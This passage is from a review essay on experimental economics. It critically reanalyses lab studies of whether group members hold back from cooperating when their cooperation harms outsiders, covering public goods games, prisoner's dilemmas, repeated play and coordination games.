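This result came from the rounds before any vote. All seven members of each group then voted on a recommended contribution for insiders, and differences between the versions appeared in the ten rounds that followed.

Engel and Rockenbach summarised their earlier paper, *We Are Not Alone*, in two different ways. In the 2009 abstract, they wrote that externalities had "almost no effect" without explicit norms, and that harm and benefit to outsiders both lowered contributions once a group had formed its own norm. They kept this wording for a 2010 conference version. By May 2011, they had revised the abstract and no longer mentioned norms. They wrote instead that harm and benefit both lower contributions whenever insiders risk falling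 behind the outsiders, and that "the mere presence of unaffected bystanders already dampens contributions."

The two summaries are compatible if they use different points of comparison. In 2009, Engel and Rockenbach compared harmed outsiders with unaffected ones. The sentence about mere presence only makes sense as a comparison with groups that have no outsiders. If the presence of outsiders causes most of the drop in contributions, harming them may not reduce contributions much further.

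Delaney and Jacobson's experiment had no unaffected outsiders, so part of the 22.9-point fall in contributions may be a reaction to the presence of outsiders rather than to the harm. One reason to doubt this is that insiders also knew about the outsiders in the other room, who had little effect on contributions.

### Richer and poorer outsiders

The 2011 abstract suggests instead that insiders may care less about what happens to outsiders than about who ends up with more. Engel and Rockenbach varied how much money the outsiders started with, so that insiders began richer, poorer or equal (Blanco, Haller and Walker, 2016, *Provision of environmental public goods*). According to Delaney and Jacobson, the presence of outsiders lowered contributions unless the starting amounts guaranteed that insiders would end up with at least as much as outsiders.

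Insiders could fall behind in the 2014 experiment even though everyone started equal. The table gives earnings in points for one round in which each insider contributes everything or nothing.

| Insiders who contribute 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Outsider who benefits | Outsider who is unaffected | Outsider who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 36 | 20 | 4 |
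| 3 | 24 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

When contributions benefit outsiders, contributors earn less than outsiders in every row, even if all four insiders contribute. When contributions don't affect outsiders, contributors earn less than them only if at least two insiders free-ride. When contributions harm outsiders, a contributor earns less than them only if no other insider contributes. So for an insider who hates being poorer than an outsider, contributing is riskiest when it helps outsiders and least risky when it harms them.

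In the later rounds of that experiment, Engel and Rockenbach found that insiders contributed about a quarter of a point more for every point by which they had outearned the outsiders in the previous round. This estimate pools the three versions, so we can't tell from it whether insiders who were harming outsiders reacted the same way.

Making outsiders richer may affect contributions differently across games that harm them. In the Erfurt game, a contributor loses 0.6 points for each point contributed, while each harmed outsider loses only 0.2, so contributing puts the contributor further behind a richer outsider. Envy should therefore discourage contributions there, but it can encourage them in Delaney and Jacobson's game, where each outsider loses more than the contributor. If contributors also lost more than each outsider in the earlier Engel and Rockenbach experiment, this would explain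 why insiders there gave less when they risked falling behind.

Inequity aversion explains Delaney and Jacobson's results poorly. They expected it to lower contributions when the outsiders were in another room, but insiders showed the least restraint in that case. Delaney and Jacobson did not vary the outsiders' starting money or ask insiders how rich they thought the outsiders were.

A fall in contributions is also weaker evidence of kindness when insiders compare their payoffs with outsiders' payoffs. An insider who stops contributing out of envy spares a harmed outsider by accident. That insider would also stop contributing to a project that helped the outsider, and Engel and Rockenbach report that contributions to helpful projects did fall in this way.

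### How partial is the restraint?

Delaney and Jacobson describe the restraint in their experiment as "quite incomplete". Contributions fell from 47 to 25 per cent, which could mean that every insider contributed half as much, or that half of the contributors stopped and the rest carried on as before. The averages for each condition don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they don't show that people give outsiders about half the weight they give insiders. A population of welfarists, coalitional players and selfish players would produce the second pattern, with hardly anyone giving outsiders partial weight.

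Some of the contributions that remained may come from confusion about the rules rather than loyalty to the group, and adding an outsider would not necessarily clear up that confusion. Suppose it accounted for 10 of the 47.8 points that players contributed before the outsiders in the room were added, and 10 of the 24.9 points afterwards. Deliberate contributions would then have fallen from 37.8 to 14.9 points, or by 61 per cent instead of 48. Delaney and Jacobson suggest that insiders kept contributing out of a preference for their own group and in the hope of being repaid, but they did not measure how much of the contributions came from confusion.

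Averaging the two research teams' findings into a moderate effect would hide the differences between conditions. Contributions fell sharply in only one condition, where the outsiders were fellow players in the same room and the insiders earned equal returns. In the other harmful conditions, contributions changed little, apart from the stakeholders' 10-point drop. The games also differ in how contributions affect total welfare. Each token contributed destroyed 4 cents in Delaney and Jacobson's equal-return game, 2 cents in the rotating one, and nothing in the Erfurt game of 2014. An impartial player has more reason to hold back in the equal-return game than in the Erfurt game, so the weaker response in Erfurt could reflect the lack of a net loss as much as any difference between the people. Neither team varied the size of the loss while keeping everything else the same, so their results can't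 show whether insiders respond to the amount of harm or only to whether there is any.

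## Does harm to an outsider reduce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

Unlike insiders in Delaney and Jacobson's public goods game, players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cannot partly reduce their contributions or respond to what others did in earlier rounds.

Engel and Zhurakhovska reported three different answers to this question between 2011 and 2014. In *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma* (2011), they called harm to the outsider "immaterial". In a 2012 preprint, they described it as a "lubricant" of cooperation. In the published 2014 article, they concluded that it significantly reduces conditional cooperation.

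### A null result with 48 players per treatment

For the 2012 preprint, Engel and Zhurakhovska had 48 active players in each treatment. As in Zhurakhovska's experiment, two cooperators earned €5 each, two defectors earned €2.45 each, and a lone defector earned €10 while the other player got nothing. If at least one player cooperated, the outsider lost between €0.30 and €9.30, depending on the treatment. With the largest loss, mutual cooperation left the two players and the outsider €4.20 worse off in total than mutual defection.

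Without harm to an outsider, 21 of 48 players (43.75 per cent) cooperated. At the greatest harm, 16 of 48 (33.33 per cent) did. Neither this nor any other difference from the baseline was statistically significant.

A gap of five people between two groups of this size is weak evidence either way. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point drop runs from a rise of about 9 points to a fall of about 30, so it easily includes a fall of 22 points, which would have halved cooperation. An experiment of this size would show no significant difference about one time in three if harm halved cooperation, and about seven times in ten if the true fall were from 52 to 38 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or with one as large as Delaney and Jacobson found among players in the same room.

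### Did harm act as a lubricant?

Players' expectations changed much more than their choices. They expected about 14 of 24 others to cooperate without harm and about 7 with harm, a drop of half, while actual cooperation at the greatest harm was only a quarter lower than in the baseline. Since people usually cooperate less when they expect less cooperation, Engel and Zhurakhovska inferred that something had kept cooperation up. By a "lubricant" they meant this finding that players cooperated more under harm than their expectations predicted.

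The 2011 preprint contains a similar finding. Players saw a neutral table of payoffs so that they would not draw on their knowledge of cartel law. Some games included harm to a third participant, some made the gains from cooperation uncertain, and some did both. Uncertainty reduced cooperation slightly. Harm did not reduce it, and was associated with *more* cooperation once Engel and Zhurakhovska controlled for expectations. The two preprints may share some data, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

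Comparing players who have the same expectations can make harm appear to encourage cooperation when it does not. A player who expects only 7 cooperators is typical when there is harm but unusually pessimistic when there is none. People who intend to defect often expect others to defect too, so the pessimistic player is more likely to be a defector. Suppose that harm changed nobody's choice and only led every player to expect 7 fewer cooperators. A typical player under harm would then state the same expectation as a pessimist in the game without harm, but would cooperate more often.

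Players also seem to have overestimated how much harm to an outsider would discourage others from cooperating. In the baseline they expected 58 per cent of others to cooperate, but 44 per cent did. Under harm they expected about 29 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who cooperated when the harm was greatest.

### The harm that a pessimist's cooperation adds

Under the "at least one" rule, players who cared about the outsider should have had a further reason to defect if they doubted that their partner would cooperate. If the harm is €9.30 and the partner has a 14 in 24 chance of cooperating, a player who cooperates adds an expected €3.88 to the outsider's loss. If the partner's chance of cooperating is 7 in 24, the expected addition is €6.59.

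A typical player, who expects 7 of 24 others to cooperate, would give up €3.19 on average by cooperating, while giving the partner €6.81 and costing the outsider €6.59. These averages combine two cases. If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs the player €5 and gives the partner €5, and the outsider is harmed whatever the player does. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the player only €2.45 and gives the partner €7.55, but it triggers the harm to the outsider.

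Someone who valued the outsider as much as the partner seems unlikely to accept that trade. The 16 players who cooperated were probably either coalitional, confused, or more optimistic than average about their partners. Optimism is plausible because the figure of 7 is an average over all players, including the defectors. A player who was certain that the partner would cooperate could have cooperated too without adding to the harm. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the cooperators' expectations separately.

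The same numbers may help explain another null result. Engel and Zhurakhovska also had players play a dictator game, and generosity in that game did not predict who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. When the harm to the outsider is greatest, we should expect roughly this result if generous people care equally about partners and outsiders. The partner's expected gain and the outsider's expected loss differ by only 22 cents, so caring more about both hardly changes the value of cooperating. This argument doesn't apply to the baseline, where cooperating harms no outsider and generous people should therefore cooperate more.

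In a later experiment without an outsider, generosity did help explain cooperation. In *When is the risk of cooperation worth taking?*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) varied what players earned if both defected, and tried to explain cooperation by four motives: efficiency, conditional cooperation, fear and greed. They measured greed with a modified dictator game, and fear by how strongly players disliked losses and risk. All four motives were significant, some only after controlling for the other three. The dictator game may therefore have failed to predict cooperation in the earlier experiment because other motives obscured the effect of generosity.

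### The reversal of 2014

In the article's abstract, Engel and Zhurakhovska report that harm to outsiders "significantly reduces conditional cooperation of insiders". The preprints had found no significant reduction. In them, harm went with more cooperation once expectations were held constant, so the sign of the effect on conditional cooperation appears to have changed. Describing the article in their review of earlier work, Blanco and colleagues add that cooperation fell further as the harm grew.

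The reason for the change is not established. Engel and Zhurakhovska do not mention the earlier finding in the new abstract, and the reversal could have come from new data, different treatments or a different analysis. The revised text of August 2014 has the same number in their institute's series as the 2012 preprint, so anyone who looks up that preprint now finds an abstract with the opposite conclusion to the original.

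The harm rule stayed the same, since Blanco and colleagues describe an outsider who loses money whenever at least one insider cooperates. But the amounts may have changed. Zhurakhovska's dissertation, also from 2014, describes an experiment in which the greatest harm was €4.80 instead of €9.30. If the article reports that experiment, its treatments differ from those of 2012.

Smaller harms would also make sense of the abstract's claim to rule out efficiency seeking as an explanation. If the harm is €9.30, cooperation lowers total earnings, so a player who wants the largest total has a reason to defect. If it is €4.80, cooperation still raises the total by 30 cents, so the harm should not deter that player.

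Engel and Zhurakhovska also exclude inequity aversion and reciprocity, and conclude that only guilt aversion can account for their findings. That conclusion is too strong if their case against efficiency rests on the fact that cooperation still raises the total payoff. Most people who care about everyone still care more about themselves. For a player who values a euro for anyone else at 80 cents, cooperating with a defector is worth €3.59 when there is no harm and −€0.25 when the outsider loses €4.80. This player would stop cooperating without feeling any guilt, even though cooperation would still raise the total.

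Their abstract reports more specifically that guilt is strongest when insiders harm the outsider and also increase their own payoff at the outsider's expense. In this game, an insider can harm the outsider without gaining from it. A lone cooperator causes the harm and earns nothing, whereas two cooperators cause the same harm and each earn €2.55 more than two defectors would. People may well feel worse when both cooperate. But in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's basic theory, guilt depends on how far the outsider's payoff falls short of what the outsider expected, not on who profits. The finding seems closer to a moral objection to exploiting people than to guilt in that narrow sense.

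### A larger experiment, with harm only if both cooperate

Haucap and colleagues ran their price-setting game online with students in Düsseldorf between January and March 2021. They recruited 408 people, but technical problems reduced the sample to 382, of whom 258 were active players. Joint cooperation cost the outsider €3 in one treatment and nothing in the other. Because both treatments included an outsider, the comparison separates the effect of harm from the effect of the outsider's presence.

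Cooperation fell from 52 per cent in the treatment without harm to 38 per cent with harm (p = 0.030). The 95 per cent interval for this 14-point drop is roughly 2 to 26 points, so the effect could be quite small or could halve cooperation. The drop in the 2012 preprint was similar, at 10 points, so the two results do not contradict each other. They differ in statistical significance mostly because the number of players differed. Johnsen and Kvaløy also found a drop, from 55 to 35 per cent, in the first round of their repeated game.

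All the players then played a second game with a new partner, and this time the active players learned each other's gender, age and number of semesters at university. Cooperation was 47 per cent without harm and 30 per cent with it (p = 0.005). This is useful support, but it does not come from an independent sample, because the same people played both games.

A drop in cooperation of 10 or 15 points protects outsiders much more under one harm rule than under the other. The table shows the outsider's chance of being harmed if players are paired at random and cooperate at the rates observed with and without harm.

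| Outsider's loss | Cooperation without harm | Cooperation with harm | Chance of harm at the first rate | Chance of harm at the second rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €9.30 if at least one cooperates | 44% | 33% | 68% | 56% |
| €3 if both cooperate, first game | 52% | 38% | 27% | 14% |
| €3 if both cooperate, second game | 47% | 30% | 22% | 9% |

If the outsider is harmed only when two players cooperate, a moderate fall in cooperation cuts the outsider's risk by about half or more. If one cooperator is enough to cause the harm, a similar fall cuts the risk by less than a fifth, and the outsider still suffers the loss more than half the time.

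Cooperation in the Düsseldorf game raised the combined payoff even counting the harm to outsiders, so players who held back were not maximising that total. Some may have cared about everyone else's money, but less than their own. Matching a partner's high price costs a player €2 and gives the partner €6. Someone who values each euro for others at 50 cents gains the equivalent of €1 by cooperating when there is no harm and loses 50 cents when there is. A rule against harming outsiders would also lead players to hold back when there is harm, and guilt might too.

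Expectations were again closely tied to choices. In the harm treatment, players who expected their partner to cooperate were more than 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate themselves, even though they had the most reason to think that doing so would cost the outsider €3. Either the wish to cooperate with a cooperative partner outweighed concern for the outsider, or players adjusted their stated expectations to fit their choices. The second is possible because players stated their expectations after choosing and earned nothing for being right.

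Haucap and colleagues found no sign that harm to an outsider increases cooperation. When they held expectations constant, harm changed men's cooperation by about 1 point and lowered women's by about 15. The same kind of analysis thus did not reproduce the earlier finding, though the objection to comparing people with equal expectations applies here too.

### Guilt-prone women

Most of the overall drop came from women. Their cooperation rate fell significantly, from 52 per cent without harm to 32 per cent with it (p = 0.013). The rate for men fell from 51 to 46 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.620). Haucap and colleagues predicted before the experiment that women would cooperate less than men when cooperation harmed an outsider. The gap between women and men in that condition had a p-value of 0.066 in a two-sided test and 0.033 in a one-sided test of their prediction.

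The evidence that harm affects women more than men is weaker than these figures suggest. The difference between the 20-point fall for women and the 5-point fall for men was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Men may also have cared more about the harm than their choices imply. The share of men who said they had focused on the active players' payoffs fell from 64 per cent without harm to 49 per cent with it, compared with a fall from 75 to 48 per cent among women.

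To see whether guilt could explain the pattern, the researchers gave players a questionnaire that described nine everyday scenarios and asked how likely they would be to react in various ways. Answers about guilt and shame were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one score. In the harm treatment, women with scores at or below the median cooperated 52 per cent of the time, the same rate as women in the treatment without harm. Women with higher scores cooperated 22 per cent of the time (p = 0.008). The corresponding difference among men was smaller and not significant.

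The score was unrelated to cooperation when the outsider was safe, which is good evidence that it captures something about harming people rather than a general reluctance to cooperate. That something may not be guilt, because the score combines guilt, which concerns what one has done, with shame, which concerns what that act implies about oneself. It is also unclear whether the trait matters only for women. In the regressions, a higher score lowered women's cooperation by 11 points and left men's unchanged, but with 79 women and 69 men, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 if the trait affected both equally.

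Haucap and colleagues also measured social value orientation, which is how much weight people give to others' payoffs when they divide money, and combined it with patience in a single score. Players who scored as more patient and more selfish cooperated more when it harmed the outsider, and the effect was strongest among men. Some of the cooperation that hurts outsiders may therefore come from people with little concern for anyone else, although such people have no obvious reason to give up €2 in a game they play once. Patience may explain part of the result, but it has no obvious role in a single choice either.

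Women were more considerate than men towards outsiders only when the active players knew nothing about each other. In the second game, where players learned about their partner, women's cooperation rate hardly changed, but men's fell significantly (p = 0.003). The shares of players who switched imply that 17 of the 69 men (25 per cent) and 27 of the 79 women (34 per cent) cooperated in that game. The gap between men and women had reversed, although the new difference was not significant.

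In the 2023 version of the paper, men cut their cooperation mainly when they learned that their partner was a woman. In an earlier version, *Gender and Collusion*, Haucap, Heldman and Rau reported that betrayal-averse men cut it when the partner was another man. Because the partner's gender differs between the two versions, this result is a poor basis for advice about who should sit on company boards. The finding about guilt-prone women appears in both versions and in the abstract of the article published in 2024.

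Guilt in the game-theoretic sense also depends on what outsiders expect, because an outsider who was sure of losing €3 could not be let down by losing it. The researchers paid outsiders €1 for correctly guessing what the active players would do, and about half guessed that both would cooperate. The active players stated what they expected of each other, but not what they thought the outsider expected, so the experiment can't show whether the women who didn't cooperate were trying to avoid disappointing the outsider or would have refused to take the money whatever the outsider expected.

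## Can harm to outsiders strengthen cooperation in repeated play?

A selfish player never cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but may do so with a partner who can retaliate in the next round. Firms in a cartel usually interact repeatedly, so Johnsen and Kvaløy studied repeated games. In their experiment, harm to an outsider reduced cooperation at first, but once players gained experience, they cooperated more in the game with harm than in the game without it.

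The 120 students, from the University of Stavanger in Norway, took part in six sessions of 20. In three sessions, they played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the other three, each defection also sent 25 units, worth about 33 euro cents, to the student organisation. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same two players would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, the computer re-paired everyone in the session. Students played about 34 matches in an hour, and they saw the two choices on screen as A and B, with no mention of collusion.

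Repetition changes which players look alike. Suppose that a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always cooperates can expect 160 units (four rounds at 40). One who defects from the start can expect 125 (50 in the first round and 25 in each of three more). Cooperating therefore gains the player 35 units. It also gains the partner 73 and costs the organisation 175. With the weights A for the partner and B for the organisation, cooperation is worth

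35 + 73A − 175B

This is +35 for the selfish player, +93 for the coalitional player with A = 0.8, and −47 for the welfarist with both weights at 0.8. Selfish players were indistinguishable from welfarists in the one-shot game but behave like coalitional players in repeated play, so a high rate of cooperation is weak evidence of loyalty to a partner.

### The reversal

| Decisions compared | Cooperation without harm | Cooperation with harm | Is the difference significant? |
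|---|---|---|---|
| First round of first match | 55% | 35% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| All rounds of first match | 44% | 23% | Yes, at the 1% level |
| First rounds of all matches | 49% | 57% | No |
| All rounds of all matches | 37% | 48% | Only at the 10% level |

Without harm to outsiders, first-round cooperation fell from about 55 to 30 per cent in the first few matches and then climbed slowly to around 60. With harm, it stayed low until about the eighth match, then rose steadily and was above 60 per cent for most of the last ten matches.

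Johnsen and Kvaløy also compared the treatments after adjusting for players' age, gender, field of study and membership of the organisation. Cooperation across all rounds was 2 percentage points higher with harm than without it in matches 1 to 10, which could easily be chance, 16 points higher in matches 11 to 20, and 21 points higher after that. The adjustment increased the overall gap from 10 to 14 points. One reason may be that women made up 67 per cent of the players in the sessions with harm and 50 per cent in the others. In the Düsseldorf experiment, women reduced their cooperation more than men when it harmed an outsider, at least while partners were anonymous.

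Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that cooperation also lasted longer when it harmed outsiders. They measured the share of each match in which a pair cooperated continuously, and this share was 11 percentage points higher with harm. But a pair that never cooperates counts as zero, so the average rises when more pairs start by cooperating, even if cooperation lasts no longer once it has started. If players were paired at random and cooperated in first rounds at the rates in the table, 32 per cent of pairs would start by cooperating when cooperation harmed outsiders, compared with 24 per cent when it did not. That gap alone could account for much of the 11-point difference.

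### Three sessions against three

The significance tests for the later matches treat different students as independent, although the students kept meeting one another. A student who meets several cooperative partners early on may start cooperating with everybody, and those partners may do the same. A whole session can drift towards high or low cooperation this way.

Counting sessions instead of students leaves only six observations. Six sessions can be split into three with harm and three without in 20 ways. Even if every session with harm had been more cooperative than every session without, a split that extreme in either direction would come up by chance 2 times in 20, so a two-sided exact test on these sessions could not give a p-value below 0.10.

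Johnsen and Kvaløy report each session's average earnings but not its cooperation rate. We can use these earnings to estimate what a player earned per round. Everyone earns 25 units if all defect and 40 if all cooperate, so higher earnings mean more cooperation. The table lists the sessions by the average length of their matches.

| Treatment | Average rounds per match | Units earned per round |
|---|---|---|
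| With harm | 3.5 | 29.6 |
| Without harm | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Without harm | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| With harm | 4.3 | 32.5 |
| Without harm | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| With harm | 4.6 | 34.6 |

Earnings in the two treatments overlap considerably. The best session without harm earned more per round than two of the three sessions with harm, and if harm had no effect, a difference in average earnings at least as large as the one observed would arise more than half the time. Earnings are much more closely related to match length than to treatment. A lottery determined match length, and players who got long matches had more opportunity to see that cooperation was profitable.

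A fairer comparison, then, is between sessions with matches of similar length. In all three such pairs, cooperation is higher in the session with harm, by 0.7, 2.6 and 1.3 units. This is some support for a real increase, but all three pairs would differ in the same direction one time in four by chance. In the pair with the largest difference, the session with harm also had slightly longer matches and played 43 of them instead of 31, so its players had more time to learn.

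The evidence for the drop in cooperation at the start is stronger, because the 120 students made their first choices before meeting any partner, so those choices were independent. With harm, 21 of 60 cooperated, compared with 33 of 60 without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference of 20 percentage points runs from roughly 3 to 37 points.

The 2018 working paper states that harm to outsiders "increases collusive behavior". Johnsen and Kvaløy write in the abstract of the 2021 article that it "tends to" do so, and that experienced players cooperate at least as much as players in the game without harm. The evidence supports the 2021 version better.

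### A partner who cooperates against expectation

Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the increase with a model from Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me* (2012). Players care about other people's payoffs, as in the formula with A and B, but the weights can change. The weight on another person's payoff rises if that person's choice leaves the player with more than expected, and falls if it leaves the player with less.

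Suppose that players in the first match correctly expect 55 per cent of others to cooperate when there is no harm to outsiders, and 35 per cent when cooperation harms them. A player who cooperates gets 40 units if the partner does too and 12 if the partner defects, so the player expects 27.4 units without harm and 21.8 with it. If the partner cooperates, the player gets 12.6 units more than expected without harm and 18.2 more with it, so cooperation should gain more weight when there is harm. A partner's defection is also less disappointing with harm, because it leaves the player 9.8 units short of the expected payoff, compared with 15.4 without harm.

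Concern for the organisation works against this. The value of matching a partner's cooperation in a single round includes 28A for the partner and −25B for the organisation, so the extra surprise must raise A by about 0.9B just to restore cooperation to its level without harm. Malmendier and Schmidt formally assume only the direction in which the weight moves. They add informally that people respond more strongly the further a favour exceeds expectations, without specifying how much more. The model therefore allows harm either to increase cooperation eventually or to keep reducing it.

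### Gifts at a client's expense

Malmendier and Schmidt developed the model to explain an experiment on gifts. A student, the decision maker, received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose between two lotteries for another student, the client. The producer of the chosen lottery earned 16 tokens and the other producer earned nothing. In each period, one producer could give the decision maker 2 tokens at a cost of 1 token, before finding out which lottery was better. Neither the client nor the producers learned which lottery the decision maker picked.

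When gifts were impossible, decision makers chose that producer's lottery 34 per cent of the time. They chose it 68 per cent of the time after receiving a gift and 21 per cent of the time when the producer had kept the token. In some periods the giver's lottery was so much worse that no client could reasonably have wanted it. After a gift, decision makers still chose it in nearly half of those periods, though they knew the producer was trying to influence them.

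Gifts had less effect in another version, which had no client and let decision makers keep whatever their lottery paid. After a gift, they chose the giver's lottery 55 per cent of the time, and almost never when that lottery was much worse. Johnsen and Kvaløy cite this as evidence that a gift works better when it harms a third party, which resembles their own finding. But the two versions also differ in who pays for returning the favour, since without a client the decision maker does.

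We can see what this does in the model. Let α be the ordinary weight on another person's token, let k be the factor by which a gift multiplies the giver's weight, and let D be the amount by which the giver's lottery is worse. Choosing that lottery gives the giver 16 tokens, takes 16 from the rival and takes D from the client. The decision maker does so if

16kα > 16α + Dα, which means k > 1 + D/16

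If the decision maker bears the loss, D counts in full, and the condition becomes

k > 1 + D/(16α)

With D = 6 and α = 0.5, the gift must multiply the giver's weight by 1.375 when a client pays and by 1.75 when the decision maker does. The gift creates the same bond in both versions, but it has more effect when a client pays because people are more willing to spend a client's money than their own. In the Stavanger experiment, cooperating cost the players the same with and without harm, so the gift experiment is not a precedent for the increase in cooperation there.

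The difference between the two versions is also uncertain. In the online appendix to the published 2017 article, Malmendier and Schmidt allow for students in the same session influencing one another, and the average difference of 10 points is then not significant (p = 0.125). The article's abstract no longer includes the earlier claim that gifts work particularly well when a third party bears the cost.

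A version with larger gifts comes closer to testing the role of surprise. Producers gave the gift 92 per cent of the time when it was worth 6 tokens, compared with 71 per cent when it was worth 2, so the larger gift was easier to expect. It was also less effective, as decision makers chose the giver's lottery 50 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent with the smaller gift. The model can explain this, but so could Malmendier and Schmidt's suggestion that a large gift makes the attempt at influence more obvious and some people resist it.

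### Loyalty or learning?

A bond of this kind forms between two people, and a match in Stavanger lasted only about four rounds. Yet players also became more willing to cooperate in the first round with a new partner, who had not yet done anything to earn extra weight. Perhaps they had learned that cooperating early would create a bond, but that explanation is more complicated than the one in which a partner's kindness comes as a surprise.

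The timing also fits the model poorly. After 20 matches in which about half of their partners had cooperated, players should have been much less surprised by cooperation, and the effect of surprise should have faded, but the gap between the treatments grew. Players may have stayed pessimistic about their partners for longer than we would expect, but Johnsen and Kvaløy did not ask them what they expected.

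Learning can explain part of the pattern without any bond. Cooperation became more common in the later matches of both treatments, probably because players learned that it earned them more. Those who had avoided cooperating for the organisation's sake may also have noticed that many others did not, or decided that they had given enough. In the first 31 matches with harm, players defected in 52 per cent of about 7,860 choices, which sent the organisation roughly 10,200 kroner, or about €23 per student. But if these players stopped holding back, cooperation would only rise to the level without harm. Either something like a bond or chance differences between sessions must explain why it rose higher.

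Harm to outsiders might also strengthen cooperation by making a partner's motives less clear. When defection pays for a donation, a player whose partner defects can't be sure that the partner was being greedy. The player may therefore not retaliate, and the pair can go back to cooperating. But the same ambiguity would also make defection safer, so it might just as well reduce cooperation.

Experience had the opposite effect in Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, where outsiders in the same room reduced contributions by more as play went on. Their players knew which round was the last, and keeping tokens always paid better in that round. In Stavanger, players did not know which round would be the last, and cooperation could pay throughout. In both experiments, players facing harm to an outsider moved over time towards the choice that paid, so neither shows that people generally become more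 or less considerate with practice.

### Would players take money as readily as they withhold it?

The student organisation only missed out on donations. If cooperation took money that an outsider already had, players might be more reluctant to cooperate, and the later increase in cooperation might not occur.

The players' own stake in the organisation probably mattered less. All of them were formally members, but only about 8 per cent said they were or had ever been. A donation of 33 cents, shared among a whole university, is worth almost nothing to the donor. Players did value the organisation's work, rating its importance at 6.8 out of 10 on average.

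Johnsen and Kvaløy also had the students choose, without a partner, between 40 units for themselves and 25 for themselves plus 25 for the organisation. Only someone who values a unit for the organisation at least 60 per cent as much as a unit for themselves would choose the second option. The results would show whether players who cared about the organisation kept defecting while the rest learned to cooperate, but Johnsen and Kvaløy do not report them.

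### Experiments that could separate the explanations

No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026. In the closest later test, by Haucap and colleagues, harm to outsiders reduced cooperation in both of two consecutive games with different partners. This doesn't contradict the Stavanger result, because cooperation in that experiment began to rise only around the eighth match. In the repeated bribery experiments that Johnsen and Kvaløy review, bribers and officials formed lasting relationships at the public's expense, but the experiments did not find that the public's loss made corruption more common.

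Judging by the spread in earnings among the original six sessions, a replication would need around 40 sessions per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. Using the same sequence of match lengths in both treatments should reduce that number considerably, because much of the spread seems to come from the lottery that sets match lengths. Experimenters could also divide each session into small groups that never mix, which would give more independent observations from the same number of students.

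Experimenters could separate surprise from learning by telling players at the start how often experienced players cooperated in earlier sessions. If harm strengthens cooperation by making cooperation surprising, accurate expectations should remove most of the increase. If players are only learning which choices earn more, the information should make them cooperate sooner.

A more direct test of the bond would be to have each player, after a match, divide a sum of money between their partner and a stranger. Malmendier and Schmidt's model implies that players should give more to a partner who cooperated despite the harm to outsiders than to one who cooperated when cooperation harmed no one.

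## Which conditions make insiders spare outsiders?

Contact with outsiders, the outsiders' relative wealth and the insiders' own experience may affect restraint. Researchers have studied five other conditions. They tested three in true social dilemmas: whether insiders can talk to each other, how deserving the outsiders seem, and whether everyone affected gets a vote. They tested the other two, how much insiders give up by sparing outsiders and how the group makes decisions, only in games where insiders can't gain by defecting on each other.

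This matters because sparing the outsider costs insiders money in those games, whereas in a social dilemma it usually pays.

### The price of restraint

Bland and Nikiforakis studied a one-shot coordination game in which two insiders earn money only if they make the same choice. Bradley (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, gives the payoffs. If both choose the low option, they get 5 units each and the outsider gets 4. If both choose the high option, they get 7 each, and the outsider's payoff varies by version. If they choose differently, all three get nothing. In one version, the high option left the outsider with −8, so the insiders could save the outsider 12 units by both choosing the low option and giving up 2 each.

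When subjects picked one of the two outcomes for all three people, with no partner to coordinate with, only 20 per cent chose to spare the outsider at their own expense. Bland and Nikiforakis (2013), in *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, concluded that effects on outsiders had a "limited effect" on decisions. The published version, *Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015), puts more weight on the effect being statistically significant, which is compatible with its being small. Insiders were more willing to pay to avoid a large harm than to avoid a small one or to create a large benefit, but many appeared to ignore even large harms when their own incentives conflicted with the outsider's interests.

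People who had spared the outsider when deciding alone often behaved as if they were selfish in the coordination game. One reason may be that an insider who chooses the low option while the partner chooses the high one leaves everybody with nothing. In the version with the 12-unit harm, a selfish insider should choose the low option only if the partner is more than 58 per cent likely to do so. For a welfarist with both weights at 0.8, two low choices are worth 12.2 units and two high choices 6.2. This lowers the threshold to 34 per cent, but a welfarist who thinks the partner is less likely than that to choose the low option will still choose the high one, as a selfish insider would.

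Bland and Nikiforakis also emphasise insiders' uncertainty about how much their partner cares about the outsider. According to Blanco and colleagues, that study found that insiders failed to coordinate more often when their choices affected a third party, whether they helped or harmed that person.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperation harms outsiders, an insider earns more by defecting, which also avoids the harm. A high cost of restraint therefore can't explain why insiders harm outsiders in this game. Among social dilemmas, the closest case to costly restraint is Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, in which stakeholders had to pay to spare the outsiders and seldom did.

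### Talk among insiders

Insiders in a prisoner's dilemma need some trust in each other before they will cooperate at an outsider's expense, and talking can build that trust. Blanco and colleagues describe a 1990 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Peregrine Schwartz-Shea and Randy Simmons in which cooperation among insiders harmed outsiders. Insiders who could communicate cooperated more, which increased the harm and lowered total earnings.

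Bradley expected the opposite in the coordination game, reasoning that people would be embarrassed to propose harming someone. The 90 subjects were students at NYU Abu Dhabi, 60 of them insiders. The outsider got 4 units if both insiders chose the low option and −6 if both chose the high one. In one treatment, each insider wrote a short message with an intended choice and a reason, and the computer delivered one of the two messages.

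The messages made no visible difference to restraint, as 50 per cent of insiders chose the low option without them and 48 per cent with them. Only 20 insiders played without messages and 40 with them, so the experiment was probably too small to detect a change of 20 percentage points in either direction. But the writers showed little sign of embarrassment in their messages. Four of the 20 who had preferred to spare the outsider when deciding alone proposed the harmful option, while only one of the other 20 switched in the outsider's favour.

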